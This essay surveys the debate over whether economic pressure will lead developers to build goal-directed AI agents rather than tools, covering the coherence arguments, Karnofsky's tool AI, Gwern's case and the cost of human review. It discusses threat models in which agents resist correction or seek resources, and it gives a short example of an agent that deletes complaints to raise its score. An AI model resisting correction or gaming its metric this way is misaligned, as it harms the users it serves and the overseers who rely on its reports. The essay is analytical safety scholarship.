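# The economic argument that developers will build agentic AI

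## From "AI must be an agent" to "AI will be built as an agent"

The economic argument for agentic AI holds that developers will build AI agents because they gain by doing so or lose by holding back. An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of an objective, whereas a tool works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it. The argument matters mostly as a step in a longer one. Many people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous argue roughly that powerful AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will differ somewhat from what people want, and that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources, keep itself running and resist correction, because these things help with almost any goal. Researchers call this last idea instrumental convergence. It does not apply to a system that pursues no goals. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins,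 however accurate it becomes, has no aim of its own that more electricity would help it achieve.

The case for risk needs a premise that powerful systems will pursue goals, and its defenders have offered two versions. Some have claimed that any sufficiently capable system must be an agent, regardless of who builds it or why. Others predict that developers will choose to build agents because they and their customers want them. The prediction is more modest because it covers only some powerful systems, though that is enough if a few powerful agents could do great harm. It also leaves more room for action. If capability brings goals with it, the only way to avoid powerful agents is to avoid building powerful systems. If the prediction is right, people might instead choose not to build agents, or someone might find a design that does the same work without goals.

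Two terms need fixing first, because much of the dispute comes from sliding between them. A goal-directed system selects its behaviour because of the outcomes it expects. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, puts it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This comes in degrees and kinds: a chess program steers towards checkmate and nothing outside the board, while a person may steer towards something decades off. A utility maximiser is a much more exact and more idealised thing. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. For a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, the same kind of average in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. In general,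 for an act *a*,

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the system's degree of belief that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if it does *a* in that state. A system need not do this sum, or contain any such numbers, to count. It is enough that its choices come out as if it did.

### The coherence argument

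The claim that capable AI must be an agent rests largely on the coherence argument, which is easiest to understand through an example. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, where "prefers" means only that it will pay a little to swap the second item for the first. It starts with A and 100 units of money. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a fee of 1. It prefers C to A, so it accepts and has 99 left. The trader then offers B for C, and then A for B, each for a fee of 1. The system now holds A again, but has 97 units. Nothing in its preferences prevents it from repeating the cycle, and after 33 cycles it has 1 unit left.

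This is a money pump, and it works because the preferences are circular. No set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and a system whose choices follow fixed scores cannot lose money in this way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's two main sources, uses pizza toppings and a single penny as his example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He also passes on a version from Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

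Omohundro, a computer scientist, had brought the idea into AI a decade earlier. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics. He gave the reasoning in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). An agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources with no benefit in return, and a system that can inspect and rewrite its own code has a motive to prevent such losses in order to become most efficient. Omohundro calls these systems "rational economic" agents throughout, which invites confusion with the economic argument. He is using the textbook theory of how a single rational agent chooses, and his reasoning does not involve the market for AI systems.

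Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But a machine much more intelligent than people would make only mistakes that people could not spot, so it would still look coherent to them.

The philosopher Adam Bales has laid the argument out so that its joints show. It begins from what mathematicians call a representation theorem. If a system's preferences satisfy four conditions, then it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. In Bales (2023), *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the conditions are, in rough terms:

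- Completeness: for any two options, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it would get otherwise.

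The argument has two further premises. The first is that a system that violates any of these conditions can be money-pumped into a sure loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to sure losses, because developers will put a great deal of work into making it competent. It follows that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales adds that the argument is useful only if knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps someone predict what it will do.

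### A utility function for every behaviour

The best-known objection is to that last requirement. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, provided the function can depend on whole histories and not just on the state of the world at a given moment. Given a system's policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible history, let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system then scores 1 at every step, and no other policy does as well. The system is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, but an observer learns nothing from this, because the same construction works for every other system.

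Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Another example is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter "A". Both count as maximising expected utility, though neither is goal-directed in any ordinary sense. No trader can exploit them, since it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them. Even the system in the money pump maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns the highest value to the history in which it goes round the circle paying 1 at each step.

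Shah argues that a twitching robot could, in principle, be intelligent. It might contain a model of the world good enough to work out how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, but have no connection between that model and its motors. One might object that no one would build such a thing. Shah fully agrees, but points out that this is a claim about what people build, which no theorem about rational choice can establish.

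Forbidding utility functions over histories, and requiring the system's preferences to be about states of the world, would exclude the "A"-picking agent and make the money pump argument work again. But this is an additional assumption, and close to the one in dispute, since a system that ranks states of the world and acts on the ranking already has something very like a goal. Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), but found the matter more complicated than Shah had made it.

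### Preferences with gaps

Another objection is that, although money pumps are bad, an agent can avoid them without having a utility function. The weak assumption is completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were truly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. Many people would still be stuck, which
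 means that they don't value the two options equally and their preferences are incomplete.

Elliott Thornley, who gave this example, argued in 2023 that an artificial agent could have such gaps without being exploited. In the supposed pump, the agent swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. It may make each trade because it does not prefer what it gives up to what it gets. It ends up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences do not require either trade, and it can avoid the loss by following a simple rule of never taking anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album, which it does not rank below the egg. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every pump of this kind. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the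 trades on offer, the rule also never makes it act against a preference. An agent with gaps does not satisfy the four conditions, so this agent is not a utility maximiser, yet no one can exploit it.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model how a system behaves rather than how it decides, but argues that the one for continuity fails. A system might prefer A to B and B to C, but refuse to accept any risk of C, however tiny, to get A instead of B. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. The system gets a lower risk of C for each penny, so it has no guaranteed loss and there is no money pump, though its choices may look foolish.

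These repairs and counter-repairs matter less for AI risk than the effort spent on them might suggest. An agent that cannot compare eggs with albums could still pursue eggs ruthlessly, and one with an absolute horror of C could go to extraordinary lengths to prevent it. Agents whose preferences are incomplete or violate continuity are not utility maximisers, but they may be just as dangerous. On Shah's objection, an agent can also count as a utility maximiser without behaving dangerously. Being a utility maximiser is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed, and the worry about resources and self-preservation depends on goal-directedness.

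### What the argument's defenders say it was for

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that it is conditional: *if* a system is pursuing outcomes, and is good at it, then expected utility is the right way to describe it. On this reading, the argument was never supposed to show that a system has goals in the first place. The original texts give this reading a fair amount of support. Shah quotes Omohundro's later paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which defines an artificial intelligence from the outset as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

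Yudkowsky's longest example works the same way. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives; a liver transplant costs $1 million and will save one. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people for less money. To avoid such waste, he must in effect put a consistent price on a life across all his decisions, even if that description would appall him. The result is real and has practical consequences. But the example assumes that Robert wants to save lives, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that logic alone does not show he must want this.

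A more ambitious version of the reply appeals to training. Developers usually train a system by grading the results of its behaviour. A system that runs in circles gets poor grades, so training will remove this behaviour, along with any eccentric preference for histories that contain it. This seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the twitching robot is a realistic possibility. Grace likewise argues against Shah that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This force can act through designers and selection, but its existence doesn't prove that every capable mind has goals.

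Neither reply supplies the premise that the risk argument was missing. On the conditional reading, the coherence argument assumes that AI systems have goals, so something else has to explain why they will have them. On the training version, they will have goals because developers grade them by outcomes. That explanation depends on what developers do, so one still has to ask why they grade systems this way and whether they will continue.

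### Shah's reasons for expecting goal-directed AI

Shah addressed that question in a January 2019 sequel, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* It clearly states the argument that replaced the one from coherence, partly because Shah had just rebutted the old argument and did not want to overstate the new one. The main reasons are these.

- Economic efficiency. People have goals and want AI to help achieve them, so it is natural to build AI that is directed at goals as well. Strictly, this shows only that the person and the machine *together* should be goal-directed. But where the machine is far more intelligent than the person, the efficient course is probably to hand over most or all of the decisions, and then the machine by itself will look goal-directed.
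- Exceeding human performance. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal can find ones that no person had thought of. Shah's example is move 37, a famous move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. A system that only copies people has no obvious route to such a move, and Shah calls goal-directed behaviour one of the few known methods for getting past human ability.
- Reinforcement learning. In this method, developers specify a reward and train the system to choose actions that bring in as much of it as possible over time. Shah guessed that it was the likeliest route to superhuman AI, and its stated purpose comes very close to the definition of a goal-directed agent.
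- Existing intelligent creatures. Humans, and perhaps some other animals, are the only generally intelligent agents there have been so far, and they seem to be quite goal-directed.

Shah also rejects predictability as a reason to build goal-directed systems. The idea is that a goal makes a system more predictable, as one can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting any of his moves. But if goal-directed systems tend towards catastrophe, being able to predict the catastrophe is a poor reason to build one.

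The reasons differ greatly in strength. The appeal to existing creatures is weak, as Shah says, because it generalises from something like a single case, and evolution produced all the examples by a blind search that AI developers don't need to imitate. Shah hedged the appeal to reinforcement learning from the start. The systems of the time mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before, and they learned in bounded episodes, so there was little reason to expect them to plan beyond the end of one. Training a chief executive this way would require letting the system run a company from start to finish many times. Shah doubted that such training would lead to very advanced AI, but later came to think it had a better chance, and so became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems. Unlike a theorem, this kind of premise can gain or lose support as the technology changes.

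That leaves efficiency and performance, which matter most to the argument. Both concern what people get out of a system, and Shah treats neither as conclusive. A machine that took instructions each morning, then planned and acted only for that day, could be extremely useful without having any long-term goal, although Shah thinks that very powerful optimisation over a single day is probably unsafe as well. Shah concludes that people will build goal-directed systems "by default", and that researchers should therefore look for other ways to get the same abilities.

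### The economic argument in steps

Later writers have given many versions of the argument, which differ in how much they emphasize profit, military advantage or scientific prestige. Most fit the following outline.

1. For many of the things people want from advanced AI, agents are more useful than systems that are not agents.
2. So developers gain by building agents, or lose to competitors by holding back.
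3. So some developers will build them.
4. So, as AI becomes more capable, powerful agents will exist.
5. These agents will be of the dangerous kind: they will pursue goals persistently enough, and over a wide enough range of situations, for instrumental convergence to apply to them.

None of the inferences is airtight, and each depends on assumptions the outline does not mention. Agents must be more useful than the best available alternative, even after subtracting the harm from their mistakes and the work of supervising them. An agent that saves an office ten hours a week but takes twelve to check loses the office two hours. Usefulness becomes a gain for the developer only if customers will pay for it and the developer does not bear the harm that agents cause. That gain leads developers to build agents only if they know how and nothing else, such as the law or their own fears, stops them.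 The argument is easier to defend because it claims only that "some" developers will build agents. Many developers are competing, and the conclusion is true if even one of them goes ahead.

The inference from "some developers will build agents" to "powerful agents will exist" assumes that those developers are at or near the frontier of capability, or will reach it later. It would fail if the most capable systems remained under the control of people who chose not to make them agents, and only weaker models ran as agents. It would also fail if turning a system into an agent made it much less capable.

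The first four steps do not imply the last, which is why it does not begin with "so". An agent is worth paying for because it finishes a task without someone approving every action, and a system can do this without having any goals beyond the task. Shah's day-long planner would satisfy steps 1 to 4 quite well. So would an agent that imitates a competent human employee, which acts on its own but, on Shah's account, need not be goal-directed, or at least no more so than the employee. To reach step 5, someone has to show that buyers will also pay for longer horizons, broader discretion and more persistence in the face of obstacles, or that training instils these qualities even if nobody asks for them. The coherence argument, had it worked, would have made this unnecessary because it attributed the same idealised form of agency to every sufficiently capable system, whereas an argument from usefulness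 supports only as much agency as is useful, plus any that arises by accident.

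## Why agents would outcompete tools

The economic argument starts from the claim that agents are more useful than the alternatives. For most of the debate the alternative has been tool AI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did the most to bring it into the discussion. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, later renamed MIRI. One of his objections, which a reader reposted on its own as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent.

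### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which looks at many possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings and get another. The program gains nothing if users follow its advice, so it has no incentive to mislead them. Karnofsky saw no reason why a far more capable program couldn't work the same way.

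He described the tool and the agent as two programs that share their first instruction. Given a fixed body of data D, both work out which action would do most to raise some quantity P, such as the chance of arriving on time:

A = the action *a* for which P(*a*, D) is highest.

The agent then executes action A, while the tool displays A with its likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. The two programs differ only in this last step, so the tool is just as good at working out what to do. Any programmer who can write the calculation as a separate step can have the program display the result, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its top candidates with a score for each.

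The forum post *Tools versus agents* uses an example to show the appeal of building tools instead of agents. A system asked to prevent human suffering might find two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, while a tool lists both and a person rejects the first. This protects people only if the tool's output makes clear what each plan involves, which is easy when each plan is a short sentence and much harder when a plan has ten thousand steps.

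Karnofsky concluded that a tool would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful. He also thought that people should, by default, picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, as a tool. He had heard several arguments against this, and his answers to two of them matter here.

One objection to tool AI was that a system needs data to score its options, and gathering data is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting it and explain why, or collect it using a short list of harmless methods. Over time, people could stop reviewing particular steps once those had proved reliable. This concession is important because it describes how a tool might gradually become an agent through a series of sensible decisions.

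The other argument was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky did not deny this, but said it called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He said theories of how to make an agent friendly would not help, because anyone greedy enough to launch an untested agent would not slow down to apply one. This early form of the economic argument assumes a reckless programmer, but later versions don't need that assumption. If an ordinary company can make money from agents that mostly behave well, the people building them may be quite careful and welcome a theory that makes their product safer.

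### Where the line between tool and agent falls

Karnofsky's line between tools and agents depends entirely on what happens after the calculation, which makes it clear in simple cases but also easy to cross. Before the 2012 critique, he had debated the point by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Singularity Institute. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a "Google Maps AGI" that predicts the outcome of every available action and reports the best one. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn this into an agent by adding a main loop, a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the best action and carries it out. He imagined a loop that repeatedly queried it for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

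Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure whether a program that could only send data would accomplish as much as a well-funded person with a body. If Tallinn is right, the predictor inside the loop is the same program as before and still has no goal, but the predictor and the loop together are an agent. A sufficiently good tool is then only a few lines of code away from being an agent. Karnofsky was relying on people not to write those lines until they were confident that it was safe. He pointed out that Google Maps does not drive your car and that no reasonable person was tempted to connect it to one. This was a poor forecast, since companies now sell rides in self-driving cars.

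The tool itself might even suggest adding the loop. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff, so for many goals the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The title and parts of the post attribute a desire to the tool, but the argument works without one. An honest management consultant might give the same advice about a capable assistant who has to ask permission for everything. The person in charge can still reject the advice, and a narrow enough question would not produce it.

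A driverless car is an agent because it chooses how to steer and brake to reach a destination and carries out those choices itself. No tool version could do the same job, because at 30 metres per second, a car that waited one second for approval would travel 30 metres before it braked. The nearest tool is a navigation display with a human driver, which is a different product. Calling the car an agent implies little else about it, since its task is narrow and nobody expects it to pursue goals outside driving, such as raising money. How far agency extends beyond such a task is a separate question about degrees of goal-directedness.

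A coding assistant is harder to classify as a tool or an agent. Suppose it fixes a bug in 200 steps by reading files, editing them and running tests. It is plainly an agent if it runs without approvals, but if a programmer must approve each step, it is close to Karnofsky's tool, because nothing happens until a person allows it. The model and its training are the same in both settings, and the user can switch between them mid-task. At 30 seconds per approval, approving every step would take the programmer 100 minutes, and they would probably be checking less carefully by the second hour. If they start approving steps without reading them, the assistant is in practice an agent that works more slowly.

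The case suggests that "tool" and "agent" describe how a system and the people around it work together more than what kind of machine it is. It also shows that Karnofsky's definition conflates who carries out a step with who decided that it should come next. Even when the programmer has to approve its steps, the assistant chooses their sequence, learns from each result and steers towards working code. The programmer can reject steps but may have no plan of their own.

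Others went further and denied that displaying a plan is different from acting. One objection in the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* is that speaking to someone is an action, so a tool that talks to people is already acting on the world. This is partly right. Drivers follow the routes on their screens, and when enough of them do, they change the traffic that the routes depend on. But the distinction is still worth keeping, because a program that picks its words based on what the listener will do next is using the listener as an instrument, while a program that reports a score is not, even if the report has large effects. The distinction depends on how the system selects its output, and an observer cannot tell this just from seeing that the system only displays text.

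### Yudkowsky's reply and Karnofsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's long reply to the critique, written the same year, is mostly about safety and difficulty. Karnofsky's sketch of a tool loops through all possible actions, but no real program can do that on a hard problem. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution exactly, it took researchers 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by inventing new algorithms. A tool that could beat human planners in general would also have to do original research, and its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what its user asked for.

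It is also hard for a tool to display its reasoning in a form people can understand. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of possible games with billions of branches. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check. Its designers could reward it for explanations that users understand, or for predictions that turn out right, but either approach could go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no treatment cost.

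Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without consulting people, contrary to Karnofsky's claim that it normally makes suggestions to them. A computer moves data around its memory without anyone's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and factory robots do the welding themselves. People mostly notice the programs that consult them. Engineers leave out human advice where it costs too much or adds too little, and Yudkowsky thought this was the usual case. He allowed that a tool might prove to be the best design, but he thought this was not obvious, and that building one safely would take the same kind of expertise as building a safe agent.

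In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he had come to take AI risk much more seriously. In 2012 he had wondered why so few experts worried about the risks, and had guessed that they had good counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. His best candidate for such a counterargument was the distinction between tools and agents. He then got to know people in the field and found that most of them had not thought about the risks. When AI researchers criticized Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after it appeared in 2014, he saw none of them use an argument like his, which lowered his confidence that the distinction mattered. He did not say that Yudkowsky's reply or the economics of automation had persuaded him.

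Karnofsky's change of mind about what other people believed is little evidence on whether tools can compete. A longer write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives technical reasons. Karnofsky had learned more about reinforcement learning and thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see why a system gave the answer it did, and a transparent calculation had been half of the tool's appeal. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. He did not give up on tools, but wrote that he now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

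### The cost of waiting for people

Tool AIs could lose to agents even if they are feasible and work perfectly well. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes the fullest case that they would. It argues that agents will be better at getting things done, because they replace slow and expensive people, and that agents will also be more intelligent.

The argument about slow people rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When someone speeds up one part of a process, the parts they left alone take up a growing share of the time and eventually set the pace. Suppose a job takes 90 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human review, 100 minutes in all. If the machine becomes *k* times faster, then

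speed-up of the whole job = 100 / (90/*k* + 10).

A machine that is 10 times faster makes the job 5.3 times faster, and a machine that is 100 times faster makes the job 9.2 times faster. No improvement to the machine can make the job more than 10 times faster. The last column below shows what the firm would gain at each stage by dropping the review.

| Speed of the machine | Machine work (minutes) | Whole job with review (minutes) | Speed-up with review | Further speed-up from dropping review |
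|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 100 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 19 | 5.3 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 12.1 times |

At first, review takes up a tenth of the firm's time, so there is little reason to object to it. By the bottom row, a competitor without reviewers finishes twelve jobs in the time the firm takes to finish one. The reviewer has become the main obstacle only because the machine has improved. Gwern therefore expects pressure to remove people to grow as AI improves, until a firm might accept an agent that is worse than the supervised system in other respects.

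Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If human decisions took up half of the delay, speeding up the rest could at most double the program's speed, and its rivals would take the profits. Such speed also makes errors harder to stop. When a program at the firm Knight Capital went wrong, staff could not work out the problem and step in before the losses mounted. Tallinn had similarly told Karnofsky in their exchange that groups with competing systems would be under enormous pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for its next human instruction.

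Trading is an extreme case, however, because being second is worth almost nothing. In most work, a firm cares less about how long each job takes than about how many it can finish and at what cost. A firm with 100 reviewers can run 100 jobs at once, so Amdahl's law doesn't limit its total output. But each job still takes ten minutes of a reviewer's paid time, and as the machine work gets cheaper, those wages become nearly all of the cost. This also gives firms a reason to remove the reviewer, though customers may be happy to pay for human review, as they do for an accountant's signature.

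The firm could also reduce the ten minutes spent on review. Better software might produce a summary that takes two minutes to check, or the firm could review only one job in ten. With the machine at 100 times its original speed, reviewing one job in ten brings the average time per job down to 1.9 minutes, almost 53 times faster than at the start. But the system then does the other nine jobs without review, so it works as an agent most of the time, even though the firm has kept its reviewer.

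In some fields, having people review a program's decisions now makes the results worse. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the game to the program but still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

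Gwern makes a similar suggestion about airline pilots, arguing that human error now accounts for the great majority of accidents. This is weaker evidence, because a count of accidents that pilots caused leaves out the flights on which a pilot noticed and corrected an autopilot error. Chess is also unusually well suited to machines, since its rules are complete, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can practice by playing millions of games.

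### When checking pays for itself

Gwern allows that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but holds that the pressure will always be there. Whether a particular check survives the pressure is a matter of arithmetic. It is worth keeping when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the share of cases in which it catches an error, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check. Take a check that costs 20 dollars and catches an error in 1 case in 100. If an error costs 1,000 dollars, the check saves 10 dollars per case on average and the firm should drop it. If an error costs 10,000 dollars it saves 100, and the firm should keep it. The break-even point is 2,000 dollars.

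Whether agents beat tools depends on the task, even within one company. The same system might answer customers' questions without supervision but need a signature before it issues a large refund. Similarly, a coding assistant may ask before deleting files but not before reading them. Competitive pressure therefore applies to each approval requirement separately, which fits Karnofsky's own remark that people could stop reviewing particular steps once they trusted them.

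The value of human review also changes as systems improve. If errors become ten times rarer, checking for a 10,000-dollar error saves only 10 dollars per case instead of 100, and the check now costs more than it saves. Greater reliability creates the same pressure to remove human review that Gwern attributes to speed. But firms give better systems bigger jobs. If the loss from an error also rises tenfold, the check is worth 100 dollars again. Human review could therefore last a long time in the highest-stakes work while it disappears from lower-stakes work.

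Firms can drop checks that they ought to keep for two reasons. First, a firm counts only the losses it will have to pay for. If 9,000 dollars of a 10,000-dollar loss would fall on others, the firm may drop a 20-dollar check that prevents an average of 100 dollars of harm per case, because its own share of that harm is only 10 dollars. Second, very rare errors may not show up in a firm's records. If an error happens once in a million cases and costs 100 million dollars, a 20-dollar check that reliably catches it prevents an average loss of 100 dollars per case. Yet after 10,000 cases there is a 99% chance that the error has never occurred, and the manager would then see a check that had never caught anything. By that point, reviewers who have approved 10,000 harmless cases in a row are probably not reading very closely either.

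These are reasons to think that competition will remove more human checks than it should, and reasons for outsiders such as insurers and regulators to push back. The economic argument requires only that human checks cost more than they save for a good deal of valuable work, which seems hard to deny.

### Choices that make a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that a system that can choose its actions will be better at inference, because much of the work of reaching a good answer consists of choosing actions. If agents were only faster than tools, a defender of tools could reply that cautious people can give up the speed and still have an equally intelligent system.

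A program that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. With results from randomly chosen temperatures, it will need a thousand or more before two are likely to fall close enough on either side of the melting point. If it chooses the temperatures itself, it can test 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Gwern cites a general result that, on a simple problem, letting the learner choose its examples cuts the number it needs from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly the logarithm of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the acceptable error.

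Gwern finds such choices at every level of modern AI. Within a single calculation, a neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep working. During training, a system can choose which examples to study and how much to adjust after each one. Programs can choose the designs of other programs. At the outermost level, a system can act on its surroundings and learn from what happens. AlphaGo reached about professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm that learned only from recordings of random movements might never see a successful grip, but one that can try things can build on its near misses. A 2026 working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI*, also treats agency as central to how intelligence develops, both in nature and in machines.

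There is very good evidence that choosing actions helps, but an "action" can be either an internal step in a calculation or something done outside the computer. When a network concentrates on one corner of a photograph, it is choosing an internal step, and the only result is a label. Karnofsky's tool could do this, and it could also decide how long to think. From late 2024, according to *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference*, developers made much of their progress by using reinforcement learning to improve models' step-by-step reasoning and by spending more computing power on each answer. That supports Gwern's claim that methods from the training of agents make systems more intelligent. But a model that reasons for an hour and then prints a proof has done nothing outside the computer that a tool is not allowed to do.

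A program can choose an experiment without carrying it out. In the melting example, it could print "test 500 degrees next" and a technician could run the test. Ten recommendations and ten approvals would give the full benefit of letting the program choose. Waiting for a person becomes a severe problem only when a system needs millions of trials, and then the problem is again that humans are slow, so the two arguments are less independent than Gwern makes them look.

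Some learning needs millions of trials, but much of it can take place in simulation or on a closed set of computers. In training, AlphaGo made an enormous number of moves, all on simulated boards. After training, the developer can use the program as an adviser that suggests moves to a human player. So a system that has to act in order to learn can still serve as a tool afterwards. Whether such training leaves the system with a tendency to pursue outcomes is a serious question, but buyers' demand for systems that act does not settle it.

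The remaining argument is strongest for skills that a system can learn only from the real world, in real time. Running a business may be one such skill. A developer who doesn't let a system act also prevents it from learning these skills.

### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents can never be worse. An agent can do everything a tool can do and more, since it can always restrict itself to communicating. Where action is no help, it does so and performs exactly as well as the tool. Where action helps, it does better. In symbols, if the tool chooses from a set of options *T*, and the agent from a larger set *G* that contains all of *T*, then

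max over *G* of *V* ≥ max over *T* of *V*,

where *V* is the value of an option. Nobody can dispute this, because the best item on a longer list is at least as good as the best item on part of it. The question is how much it says about real systems, which have to find the best item first.

Gwern writes that to outcompete a tool, an agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to make up for what it loses while exploring. The second condition can easily fail. Suppose a tool reliably earns 10 dollars a day. An agent could eventually earn 12, but it first has to spend 30 days experimenting, during which it earns only 4 a day. It would then be 180 dollars behind and, gaining 2 dollars a day, would need another 90 days to catch up. Anyone who needs the system for less than four months would earn more with the tool. Expensive mistakes during exploration would delay the break-even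 date, and the agent may never break even if one of them ruins the business.

The comparison also assumes that everything else is equal. Gwern acknowledges that the agent's approach is harder to implement and may need much more computing power to train, and that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. With a fixed budget, a developer may have to choose between a very good tool and a mediocre agent. The proof doesn't cover that choice, though Gwern expects agents to become more favorable as computers and datasets grow.

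The argument also requires *V* to measure what the user cares about. This condition is unstated, but it is the important one for AI risk. With more options, a system that maximises its own score can score at least as high, but this helps the user only to the extent that the score matches the user's interests. For example, a company might score its system by how few customer complaints are still open at the end of the day. As a tool that can only draft replies, the system does best by writing helpful ones. As an agent, it can also delete complaints, which raises its score but makes the service worse.

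An agent that chooses not to act is not quite a substitute for a tool, because cautious buyers pay partly for the assurance that the system *cannot* act. Where customers or regulators care about this, tools have an advantage that no agent can match by good behaviour alone. It is unclear how much of the market this applies to.

### Barak's forklift

*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), offers a different way of separating intelligence from agency. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. The forklift adds strength without needing plans of its own. Barak thinks that GPT models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, add intelligence in the same way. A good enough predictor can help with almost any problem that someone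 can put into writing. The predictor is not an agent, but an agent, whether a person or another program, can use its intelligence.

When a reader raised Gwern's essay, Barak replied that he was not defending the position it attacks. He agreed that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits. He also did not say that humans must always stay in the loop. He and Gwern therefore do not disagree on the argument that people are slow and costly.

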